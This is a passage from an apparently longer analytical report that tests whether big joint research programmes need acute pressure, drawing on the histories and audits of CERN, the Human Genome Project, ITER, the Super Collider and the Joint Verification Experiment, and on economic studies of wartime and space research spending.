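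Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September a few delegations said they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) lists three more sessions between January and March 2027. The scientists in Shanghai published the coronavirus genome in 2020 without waiting for any such terms.

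## Histories and audits of joint programmes begun without an emergency

A single counterexample would refute the strong form of the pressure claim, which holds that governments start large research efforts only under an acute threat. The usual candidates are CERN, the Human Genome Project and ITER. All three are joint programmes, so they also bear on whether several states can run such efforts together. Each had political motives, though, and counts as a counterexample only if none of those motives amounted to acute pressure.

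### CERN, from Lausanne to Geneva

*An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961), by a physicist who helped set up the laboratory, traces it to physicists and politicians who needed each other. The physicists wanted large accelerators, which speed up particles so that researchers can study their collisions. A new accelerator in California had begun producing discoveries in 1947, and no European government would pay for a comparable one alone. The politicians wanted a joint project that would give people visible proof of European unity.

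Physicists and diplomats met partly by accident, when the United Nations commission that debated the Baruch Plan called in physicists as experts. The physicists got to know diplomats there and learned how to work with them.

In December 1949, at a conference on European culture in Lausanne, the French official Raoul Dautry read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing a laboratory that several states would fund together. The message did not mention nuclear physics. Governments were readiest to spend money on atomic energy, but it was also the subject they most wanted to keep secret. By the middle of 1950 the physicists had therefore settled on high-energy physics, the study of particles smaller than an atom, which was close enough to atomic energy to share its prestige and had no obvious military use.

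In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded the general conference of UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, to pass a resolution supporting regional research centres. The resolution gave Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, authority to act, but he had almost no money. Italy, France and Belgium together pledged about $10,000 for the first studies.

Others were less interested. The French diplomat François de Rose had toured European capitals in 1949, and CERN has published his memories of the trip. Scientists told him they were afraid that a big centre would use up the money for their own laboratories, and governments did not understand the idea. (He says that the scientists were wrong, because research funding rose once CERN started asking for it.)

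Auger chose a group of expert consultants himself, whereas organisers of such projects usually began by asking governments to appoint delegates. From May 1951 the consultants worked out what to build and what it would cost, before any government had to take a position. They wanted an accelerator as powerful as any in the world, and a smaller conventional one that could start sooner. They also suggested a provisional organisation that would spend 12 to 18 months and at most $250,000 on detailed plans. Members could keep the plans and use them at home, whether or not the joint project continued.

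Eleven governments signed an agreement on these lines in February 1952, and enough of them ratified it within three months. Kowarski attributes the speed to the small sum involved. Britain stayed an observer but paid a "gift" and took part in most of the work.

The provisional organisation compared sites near Copenhagen, Paris, Arnhem and Geneva. According to the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef (2024), Arnhem had a serious chance, but the members chose Geneva in October 1952. Over 70 per cent of the canton's voters later approved. Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954, almost five years after the Lausanne conference.

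By then the estimate for the first seven years had risen from 120 million to 130 million Swiss francs. The Netherlands had agreed to pay 3.65 per cent of the cost, which on that estimate comes to:

0.0365 × 130m francs ÷ 7 years ≈ 680,000 francs a year

This was about $155,000 at the exchange rate in the planners' budget, a small enough sum for a government to spend on physics without the pressure of an emergency.

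### The rules in the convention

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) settles most of the questions that a joint laboratory has to answer. These are its main rules, in the version that members amended in 1971:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each state sends at most two delegates and has one vote. Budgets need two-thirds of the votes cast. |
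| Who pays? | Contributions follow average national income over three years. The council can cap the largest share and reduce a poor member's. |
| What if a member doesn't pay? | It loses its vote once it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years. |
| What do latecomers owe? | An extra payment towards equipment that the others have already bought. |
| Who directs the staff? | A director-general whom the council appoints. Staff may not take instructions from any government. |
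| Who may see the results? | Everyone. CERN must publish its findings and may not work on military requirements. |

Germany pays far more to CERN than Greece does but has the same vote on its council. CERN publishes its research openly, so the council has less to divide among members, and equal voting is easier to accept than it would be if the council were dividing up patents or weapons designs. Members need not share information they consider sensitive for their own security, so joining CERN did not expose their weapons programmes.

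In the late 1950s, some CERN members could not put together a single university group in nuclear physics. Having one vote each would have meant little to a country with no physicists to send. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), written by a historian of the laboratory, describes how CERN trained physicists from these countries and lent instruments to their national laboratories. As a result, the weaker members got more for their contributions, and CERN had more people who could use its machines.

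### How much pressure there was behind CERN

Kowarski credits CERN's quick start to a sharply defined goal, the presence of scientists at every stage of planning, and a willingness to begin cheaply. The historian John Krige gives foreign policy a much larger role. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004), he argues that the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made the American government more willing to share nuclear knowledge with its allies, because it had little monopoly left to protect. He adds that the government also wanted to rebuild West Germany as a barrier to communism, within European institutions that would restrain the country.

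Rabi's proposal fitted both aims. He named West Germany as a possible member before it had joined UNESCO, and he opposed including a nuclear reactor. Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, explains that the French were promoting a reactor, which would have shut Germany out.

American science stood to gain as well. President Truman had recently announced his support for the hydrogen bomb, and work on it was drawing American physicists back to weapons research. Strong European laboratories could carry on with the open research. A 1950 State Department report, which Rabi helped prepare, noted that Americans could also discreetly learn at scientific meetings how good their Soviet colleagues were.

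In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, objects to the emphasis on Rabi, arguing that the Florence resolution mostly summed up what Europeans had already proposed. But he also quotes Rabi's view in 1984 that the atomic bomb "had a large part in making CERN possible". The two accounts are compatible, because Europeans had the plan and American approval removed a reason for their governments to hesitate.

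The founders also hoped to stop Europe's best physicists from leaving for the United States. Their emigration was a form of competitive pressure, but it came from an ally and worked slowly.

None of this amounts to an acute threat, because no government expected to suffer harm by a particular date if CERN did not exist. The Korean War broke out within weeks of Rabi's resolution, so governments negotiated the convention at a time of real military alarm. Even so, they kept CERN away from anything that might have helped them fight. If the Cold War itself counted as acute pressure, there would be almost no Western programme before about 1990 that could test the strong form.

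### The fusion laboratory that CERN's members did not build

The same governments turned down a similar proposal four years later. In 1958 Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declassified much of their work on fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. CERN's managers proposed working with Euratom, the nuclear energy organisation that five CERN members and Luxembourg had just formed, to study what Europe should do next. The study could have led to a European fusion laboratory.

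Britain was well ahead of the other European members in fusion and had little wish to help them catch up. It also opposed Euratom. Members outside Euratom blocked the first version of the plan, leaving only a study group that exchanged information for a while and then stopped meeting. Britain began building its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, in 1960.

This episode belongs in the table's cell for no acute pressure and no large mobilisation, which is the hardest to fill. It also helps to explain CERN, which involved the same countries and many of the same people at a similar stage of the Cold War. But fusion promised to be commercially valuable, and one member, Britain, already had a lead. Britain had been in the opposite position in 1942, when the Americans pulled ahead on the atomic bomb and lost interest in a joint project.

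### How the Human Genome Project divided the work

Most of the Human Genome Project took place after the Cold War, so it is a cleaner test. It began in two American agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Department of Energy had long studied how radiation damages genes and had large laboratories that could take on new work, but NIH soon became the bigger funder. The project formally started in October 1990, with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years.

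Some American politicians worried that Japan would overtake the United States in biotechnology. James Watson, who ran the NIH part of the Human Genome Project, threatened to withhold data from Japan if it did not pay more. Economic rivalry therefore helped the project win support, but no government was responding to an emergency.

About 20 centres in six countries eventually took part in the Human Genome Project, without a treaty or a common budget. They divided most of the genome by chromosome. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge did about a third of the work. A French centre took chromosome 14, German and Japanese laboratories shared chromosome 21, and a Chinese group joined late and sequenced part of chromosome 3.

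The work was unusually easy to divide. A DNA sequence is a long text in four letters, so stretches sequenced in Cambridge and St Louis could be joined if they overlapped and contained few errors. A centre that fell behind delayed its own chromosome, and another centre could take over part of it.

### The Bermuda rules

Dividing the sequencing by chromosome only works if each centre knows what the others are doing. The project's leading scientists met in Bermuda in February 1996. According to yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible*, they agreed to put all the project's human sequence in the public domain, release it within 24 hours, and tell the Human Genome Organisation, an association of scientists, which parts they intended to sequence next.

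The 24-hour rule applied to assembled pieces longer than one or two thousand letters. The NIH's genome institute had given its researchers six months, and it switched to 24 hours in April 1997, according to NHGRI (2012). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* reports that participants at a second Bermuda meeting that year asked funding agencies to make sure that scientists followed the rules. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) finds that formal policies were in place by early 1998, two years after the first meeting.

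The idea of sharing data daily came from biologists who studied a small worm (Cook-Deegan 2017). They had done this in their own sequencing project, which let them catch each other's errors and avoid repeating work. For human DNA, daily sharing also made sequences harder to patent because they were already public.

Scientists wrote the rules, but the largest funders could enforce them. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90 per cent of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with immediate data release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project. A funder that pays for most of a federated programme can act as its central authority, even though the programme formally has none.

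### Celera and the race to a draft

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later called Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for a few hundred million dollars. Celera would break the whole genome into random pieces and reassemble them by computer, without first mapping where each piece belonged. It planned to sell access to its data. The public Human Genome Project was halfway through its 15 years and had finished only a few per cent of the sequence.

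The Wellcome Trust announced within days that it would greatly increase its funding. That autumn the public project set the end of 2001 as its target for a rough draft, and in March 1999 it brought the target forward to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts at the White House in June 2000. The public project finished its full sequence in April 2003, two years earlier than first planned.

This is fairly good evidence for the weak form of the pressure claim, because the goal stayed the same and the timetable changed soon after a rival appeared. Faster sequencing machines arrived at about the same time, however, and the public centres would have bought them anyway. (The company that made the machines was also Celera's parent, and it sold them to both sides.)

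Celera could download the Human Genome Project's public data every day and combine them with its own, while the public centres could not see Celera's data. Open publication had made it easier for scientists in six countries to work together, but it also helped their competitor. Celera arrived almost eight years after the project started, so competition with it can't explain why governments began the project.

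### ITER and its 21 years of negotiation

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and called for international cooperation on fusion. They wanted a sign of better relations, and fusion was convenient because nobody expected a working power station for decades. The resulting project, ITER, therefore grew out of easing tensions between rivals.

The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European Community began designing a reactor in 1988. Ten years later they had a design that their governments thought too expensive. The United States left, and the others told the engineers to cut the cost by about half. The United States rejoined in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005. By then Europe and Japan had been arguing for several years over where to build the reactor. Europe got Japan to accept Cadarache, in southern France,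 by promising it a fifth of the staff posts, some of Europe's contracts and joint projects in Japan. The seven members signed the agreement on 21 November 2006.

The agreement came 21 years after the summit, compared with less than five years for CERN. Part of the difference is technical, since nobody in 1985 knew how to build such a reactor. But governments also had little need to hurry, because relations with Moscow soon improved for other reasons and oil was cheap for most of the 1990s.

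### In-kind contributions and the gaps between parts

Europe took on about 45 per cent of ITER's construction and each of the other six members about 9 per cent. Around 90 per cent of the contributions are in kind (Blackler 2015, *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement*). Each member's domestic agency contracts with companies in its own country and ships the finished parts to France. A central organisation at Cadarache is responsible for the design and assembles the machine.

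ITER's members liked supplying components because they could spend the money at home and their companies would learn how to build a reactor. Several members wanted experience with the same technologies, so six of the seven made superconducting cable for a single set of magnets, although one or two suppliers would have been simpler to manage. CERN's members mostly pay cash, and CERN normally buys from the cheapest qualified bidder, with some preference for companies from member countries whose firms have won few contracts.

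ITER credits a member for each part it supplies at a value negotiators fixed in advance, whatever the part actually costs. Members therefore have good reason to control the cost of their own parts, but much less reason to care whether their savings cause problems for others.

The trouble shows up where parts meet. Suppose that engineers at Cadarache discover that a support has to move by a few centimetres. The agency that is making the part has to reopen its contract and ask its own government for more money. In ITER's early years the director-general could neither order the agency to do this nor easily pay for it. The central organisation was responsible for making the parts fit but had no contracts with the factories. The agencies had the contracts, but nobody would judge them on whether the whole machine worked. With eight organisations there are also many relationships to manage:

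8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs

The reactor's vacuum vessel, for example, is a steel ring of nine sectors that will hold the hot gas. Europe first agreed to make seven and South Korea two, but Korea took over two of Europe's when the European work fell behind. Before joining the sectors, workers fit each one with a thermal shield from Korea and two magnet coils from Japan or Europe. Each fitted sector weighs about 1,100 tonnes, and workers have to position it to within millimetres.

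Some of the sectors arrived with edges too uneven to weld. Then tests in late 2021 revealed leaks in the thermal shield's cooling pipes. According to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, stress from bending and welding had combined with traces of chlorine from the silver coating to crack the steel. As a result, workers had to lift out a complete module that they had already lowered into the reactor pit.

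### The 2013 management assessment

The ITER agreement requires an independent review of management, according to the ITER Organization's *2013 ITER Financial Statements*. An American firm under William Madia carried out the review for 2013. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that the reviewers called the leadership "weak", found that it lacked urgency and wanted the members to choose a new director-general faster. They also said that the central staff did not yet see their own success as dependent on that of the domestic agencies, and that they should.

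ITER's governing council let only a few senior managers and council members read the assessment. The nuclear engineer Bob Iotti explained that the council had feared a leak, because people who did not know the ITER agreement might take the project for "a major failure" (*ITER Fusion Project Gets Slammed by Review*, The Dragon's Tales, 2014, reposted from *Science*).

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Ernst & Young, commissioned by the European Parliament, judged that Europe's domestic agency had not been "fit for operation" when it became independent in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013). American reviewers found that ITER's design was only 55 per cent complete and that Cadarache had too few people who could manage integrating parts from so many countries, according to IFPiLM's *US taking a hard look at its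 involvement in ITER*.

The estimates for the American share show how little anyone knew about the cost. In 2005 officials expected the share to cost $1.1 billion, with completion in 2013. By 2014 the estimate had risen to $3.9 billion, with completion in 2032, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The American reviewers used a figure of $6.5 billion at about the same time. If every member's costs had grown like America's, these two figures would imply totals of $43 billion and $71 billion for the whole machine. Costs probably grew differently for each member, because members pay different prices for different parts, but without common accounts nobody could say how far off the totals were.

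The council accepted all the recommendations in February 2014, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research. A new director-general, Bernard Bigot, took over in March 2015. He ran the project through a board made up of himself and the heads of the domestic agencies, and he had a reserve fund to pay for design changes. These reforms addressed the gap between responsibility and authority. Progress improved afterwards, but the cracked pipes and uneven sectors came from factory work, and the reforms could not undo contracts that the agencies had signed years earlier.

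### The 2024 schedule and the position in 2026

ITER announced a new schedule in 2024, and the size of the delay depends on which milestone one uses:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiments | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

The first delay is less serious than it looks, because the old plan included a brief early test with much of the machine missing, while the new one starts real research with a more complete reactor. The last row is the best measure of the delay, because deuterium and tritium are the fuels that would produce large amounts of energy. Sözcü puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion.

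Workers lowered the sixth of the nine modules into the pit in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the new schedule, according to 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. Staff held a ceremony for the ninth and last vessel sector on 5 October, 16 years after work on it began. They hope to install the final module in mid-2027. Repairs to the edges of the sectors took three years and ended in 2026, according to *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, in the site's Russian edition.

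ITER now has commercial rivals, as the Human Genome Project did in Celera. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* counts 66 private fusion projects in an International Atomic Energy Agency database. These rivals are less able to speed up ITER than Celera was to speed up the genome project, because sequencing centres could buy more machines and run them in parallel, whereas ITER has to install its modules in order.

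### The Superconducting Super Collider

The United States had already designed the Superconducting Super Collider when it tried to bring in partners. The collider was to be the largest accelerator in the world, in a tunnel about 87 kilometres around under Texas. President Reagan approved it in 1987 as an American project. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), testimony from Congress's auditors, states that nobody expected the collider to bring direct national security benefits.

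The Department of Energy's cost estimate for the Super Collider rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991, and the department counted on $1.7 billion from abroad. By the end of September 1992 it had about $15 million in pledges, labour and materials from India, Russia and China, less than 1 per cent of the goal, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Most of the money would have had to come from Japan. *Congress Urged to Fully Fund Super Collider* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the US government had first asked Japan for around $2 billion and that Japan had not decided. The department later told Congress that it was confident of only $400 million in all, according to GAO (1992) in an update to its audit.

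Potential partners had little to bargain for because the Americans had already chosen the site, the design and the director, and physicists from other countries expected access to the machine whether or not their governments paid. By contrast, CERN's founders had agreed on their own machine, its site and each country's share before they asked anyone for large sums.

By 1993 the auditors expected the Super Collider to cost more than $11 billion. Congress cancelled it that October, after the department had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The missing foreign money was one of several reasons. The Cold War had ended, Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and the project was competing for funds with the space station, which had survived in the House that June by a single vote. The station had contractors in more states, and partners in Europe, Japan and Canada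 were already building parts for it.

After the cancellation, many American physicists turned to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million in equipment and services to the collider, without becoming a member of CERN.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it by 1987, because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves, which instruments can detect from far away. The strength of the waves depends on the local rock as well as the bomb, and American officials argued that seismic readings could not show whether a test was just over the limit. They wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb.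 The explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers calculate the size of the blast from how fast the cable shortens. CORRTEX required letting foreign experts onto the test site.

The foreign ministers agreed in principle on a joint experiment in September 1987 but could not agree on the method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The two countries resolved this by using both methods on the same explosions. They set off one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September, and scientists from both sides took measurements at each. The Nevada test cost $25 million, well within the usual range for American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviet hosts let an American team bring its own drilling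 rig.

The experiment was the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), one of the American negotiators remembered political worries, technical problems and cultural differences. But the two governments used the results to agree on rules for checking compliance, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

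The experiment was too small to count as a large mobilisation, so it does not test the strong form. It is more useful as evidence about cooperation between rivals. CERN's members worked together because none would pay for the machine alone. The United States and the Soviet Union could easily afford their own tests, but neither would have trusted the other's data, so they had to make the measurement together, with both sides watching.

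### Speed, cost growth and durability

| Programme | Proposal to formal start | Start to main result | Cost growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's first large accelerator | 1949 to 1954 | 5 years | 8% in the early seven-year estimate | CERN still operates |
| Human Genome Project | 1985 to 1990 | 13 years, 2 fewer than planned | None in the American budget | Complete in 2003 |
| ITER | 1985 to 2006 | 33 years, if the 2024 schedule holds | American share up 3.5 times by 2014 | Under construction |
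| Super Collider | 1983 to 1987 | None | Estimate doubled in six years | Cancelled in 1993 |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1987 | About 1 year | No estimate | Treaty in force in 1990 |

How closely a programme's parts depend on each other seems to affect its speed more than the number of countries involved. CERN, with 12 founding countries, and the genome project, with six, both finished their first major task sooner than ITER will with its seven members. Genome centres exchanged sequence data, and CERN had a single staff and budget. ITER's members divided up a machine whose parts have to fit to within millimetres, and left the contracts with seven separate agencies. The Super Collider doubled in cost under a single government, so joint management is not the only cause of overruns.

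The form of the commitment seems to have mattered a good deal to how long programmes lasted. Congress could end the Super Collider in an ordinary annual vote. CERN's members have a treaty obligation to pay, and the laboratory carried on after Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969 (Spain rejoined in 1983). By early 2025 it had 24 members.

The in-kind contributions that slowed ITER down also tie its members together, which has made the project very hard to break up. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's members decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse, which it did in November 2024. Russia has stayed in ITER, where it is a full member and was making parts that the others needed.

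CERN, the genome project and ITER make the strong form of the pressure claim hard to defend. They show that governments can start joint research that is very large for its field without an acute threat. A defender could still raise the threshold for what counts as large, since none of these programmes took a noticeable share of a country's economy. Even the Super Collider, at about $1 billion a year, would have taken less than 0.02 per cent of American GDP, under a twentieth of the peak share for the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

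### What audits reveal that histories do not

Historians know how a project ended and tend to look for the causes, while auditors record what managers believed at the time. The Super Collider had $15 million from abroad, which looks hopeless in hindsight, but the Department of Energy had expected only $20 million by then, so officials could report that they were nearly on target. The auditors saw that the budget needed another $1.1 billion from abroad by 1996.

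Auditors can also show that managers lack information. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main contractor still had no fully working system for tracking cost and schedule. In December 2013, ITER's director-general told an American audience that the domestic agencies had signed agreements for 82 per cent of the in-kind work by value (Motojima 2013). Signed agreements were a poor guide to finished parts, and in the same slides he called for an urgent stop to the slippage. The auditors attributed the slippage to the relationship between ITER's central organisation and the agencies.

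Audits can affect the projects they describe. AIP's *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993) predicted that opponents would cite the auditors' findings for the rest of the year, although the Department of Energy disputed them. ITER's council had the same worry when it restricted its assessment. A project that permits outside audits may therefore look worse than one that doesn't. Nobody published a comparable outside audit of CERN in the 1950s, and its good reputation for those years rests largely on accounts by people who worked there and histories that drew on its own archives.

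Auditors also take the goal as given. They check whether managers are meeting it at the promised cost and seldom ask why governments chose it, so their reports contain little about pressure. Their standards can lead them to fault a gamble that later turns out well. CERN's interim managers began excavating near Geneva in May 1954, four months before the organisation legally existed, and by September they and their predecessors had spent about 3.7 million francs. An auditor who visited that summer might well have told them to stop, but Kowarski praises them for saving years of work.

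## Statistical studies of mobilised research and of scientific talent

Histories and audits cover one programme at a time, so they can't show what the same laboratories and towns would have done without the money. Economists try to estimate this by comparing places, industries or scientists that a mobilisation affected heavily with similar ones that it hardly affected. They check that both groups were following the same trend beforehand, and treat any later divergence as an estimate of the effect.

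### Wartime contracts and later patents

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, applied this method to OSRD, the agency behind most American civilian war research. They collected all 2,254 of its contracts and, with records from the Manhattan Project and the Army, identified 3,137 patented inventions that came out of the work. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

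They sorted American patents from 1930 to 1970 into clusters, each consisting of one technology field in one county. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD share, which is the fraction of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. In words, their main equation is:

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + the cluster's usual level + the year's national level + error

They estimated β separately for each period. If OSRD made no difference, β should stay near zero. The table below converts their estimates for patents without federal funding into the effect of doubling a cluster's OSRD share, relative to 1930–1934.

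| Period | Extra patents from a doubled OSRD share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1935–1939 | 0% | −2% to 1% |
| 1940–1944 | 0% | −3% to 2% |
| 1945–1949 | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| 1950–1954 | 6% | 2% to 10% |
| 1955–1959 | 10% | 4% to 15% |
| 1960–1964 | 14% | 8% to 21% |
| 1965–1970 | 17% | 9% to 24% |

Before the war, the clusters that OSRD would later favour grew no faster than the others. They began to pull ahead in the 1950s, and the gap was still widening at the end of the 1960s. Someone who evaluated the programme five years after the war would have found almost no effect on private invention.

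Gross and Sampat read their coefficients directly as percentages. This overstates the effect of a doubling by about a third, because a doubling adds only 0.69 to a natural logarithm. Correcting for this would reduce their main figures for all patents from 20 to about 15 per cent by 1960, and from 30 to about 23 per cent by 1970.

The main objection is that OSRD did not choose its contractors at random. It wanted the best researchers in promising fields, and these might have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their military use, with little thought for civilian markets, and that the clusters had grown in parallel until 1940. Another problem is that their equation controls for the national level of patenting in each year but not for the level in each field, so a general post-war boom in electronics could look like an effect of OSRD. They partly answer this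 by running the equation on electrical and electronic patents alone. The estimate is then larger, about 40 per cent by 1970, so the boom can't be the whole explanation.

They also tested explanations for why the effect lasted. Patents that cited OSRD inventions did not account for it, and neither did patents by OSRD contractors. Clusters with little government-funded invention after the war grew about as much as those with a lot. New companies had started patenting in the favoured clusters, and existing ones had moved research there from other counties and fields. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the wartime radar laboratory, patents in communications rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level.

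The whole effect came from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. A programme that spread its contracts evenly among regions or member states might therefore not reproduce it.

Some of the growth in these counties may have displaced patenting elsewhere, because patenting declined after the war in clusters with a small OSRD share. To see whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France. In the fields where OSRD had been most active, American patents rose over 50 per cent more. This comparison is weaker than the one between counties because Germany had occupied France and bombed Britain, and the American government kept buying military electronics throughout the Cold War.

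### The space race and local industry

The moon programme is a test of whether large public research programmes generally create new centres of industry. But NASA hired companies that were already good at the relevant work, so their growth is weak evidence of the programme's effect. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) addressed this problem with declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which described what spaceflight required regardless of which American companies looked promising. They matched the wording of the reports to older American patents to identify which industries in which counties had been working on similar things before 1958.

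Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft covers 86 urban counties and 19 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1992. It combines three comparisons: between the periods before and after the space race began, between places with and without early skills in space technology, and between the two main space industries (transport equipment and electronics) and all others. The groups had followed similar trends before 1958.

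In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the published results, Kantor says that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50 per cent. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The space companies became larger without becoming noticeably more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3. Florida State University (2026) compares this with a multiplier of 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general.

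The multiplier is much less certain than the growth of the space companies. It was 1.6 in the 2023 draft, more than five times the published figure, and Gross and Sampat cite an even earlier version as finding a "large" multiplier and faster productivity growth. Both the 2023 draft and the published paper report that productivity did not rise, so that conclusion is safer than any particular multiplier.

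A comparison between counties would also miss any gains that all counties shared, for example if the moon programme improved integrated circuits for every company in the country. Kantor and Whalley also left out effects outside manufacturing, as well as the money NASA spent in its own centres and at universities. Universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the people working on NASA projects in 1965, though they may have produced a larger share of the ideas that others could use.

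Kantor explains the small effects by saying that NASA combined existing technologies to achieve one feat, while basic research would have spread further. This would help explain the contrast with OSRD, which worked on many technologies with civilian uses. But OSRD's research was also mostly applied, and Gross and Sampat mainly counted patents while Kantor and Whalley mainly measured factory output. NASA patents also increased in the favoured places, and more so after the moon landings than before. With only two programmes, measured differently, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast is real.

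### Studies of the whole economy

In *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026) are more optimistic about public research. They used US national data from 1947 to 2018 to estimate how the economy responded to unexpected changes in public research spending, and found strong and lasting growth in economic activity. National data include the widely shared benefits that Kantor and Whalley could not measure. But the data cover only one economy, and the events that raised research budgets, such as Sputnik, often raised other spending too. The two studies also cover different kinds of research, since most public research was not part of the race to the Moon.

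*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines whether public money replaces research that companies would have paid for anyway. It uses data on industries in rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments and companies may both spend more on an industry simply because it is promising, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The paper therefore focuses on changes in research spending that can be predicted from defence budgets, which governments set mostly for military and political reasons.

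In the working paper, Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. If companies spend $200 billion on research and the government spends $100 billion, an extra $10 billion from the government would lead companies to spend another $10–12 billion. The estimate has changed between versions of the paper. ITIF (2019), a think tank in Washington, reported 4.3 per cent from the paper as it stood in November 2019.

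Military purchases are the biggest problem for this method. A government that expects a war orders more aircraft as well as more research on aircraft, and companies may increase their own research to win those orders. Moretti and colleagues also measured research partly by company spending. If scientists' pay went up, some of the extra spending bought no extra research, although the productivity gains they found suggest that some of the money did fund more research.

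### How much research a doubled budget buys

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examines how government research spending affects scientists' pay. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained researchers changes slowly. Using wage data from a large American household survey, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same rises, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, Postrel's commentary on the study.

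Goolsbee concluded that because of these pay rises, the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a policy that seemed to produce 100 units of extra research would have produced only 67 to 77. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research. The main objection is again that governments tend to raise research and weapons spending together, so the pay rises may partly reflect demand for aeronautical engineers in aircraft factories. The shortage should also ease as more students train, although that takes years, as it did after Sputnik.

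A small example shows how the supply of researchers limits a crash programme. Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $100,000, and that its whole budget of $100 million goes on their pay. The government doubles the budget. The result depends on the elasticity of supply, written ε, which is roughly the percentage increase in researchers that follows from a 1 per cent rise in pay. If the whole budget still goes on pay, then:

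researchers after ÷ researchers before = 2^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

| Elasticity of supply (ε) | New salary | Researchers | Extra research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 0.2 | $178,000 | 1,122 | 12% |
| 0.5 | $159,000 | 1,260 | 26% |
| 1 | $141,000 | 1,414 | 41% |
| 2 | $126,000 | 1,587 | 59% |

With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the money buys about an eighth more research, if new researchers are as good as existing ones. In this model, Goolsbee's figures correspond to an elasticity of between 2 and about 3.3, so the problem is much milder for ordinary budget changes. The upper rows are more relevant to a new field in its first year or two, when almost nobody outside it has the right training.

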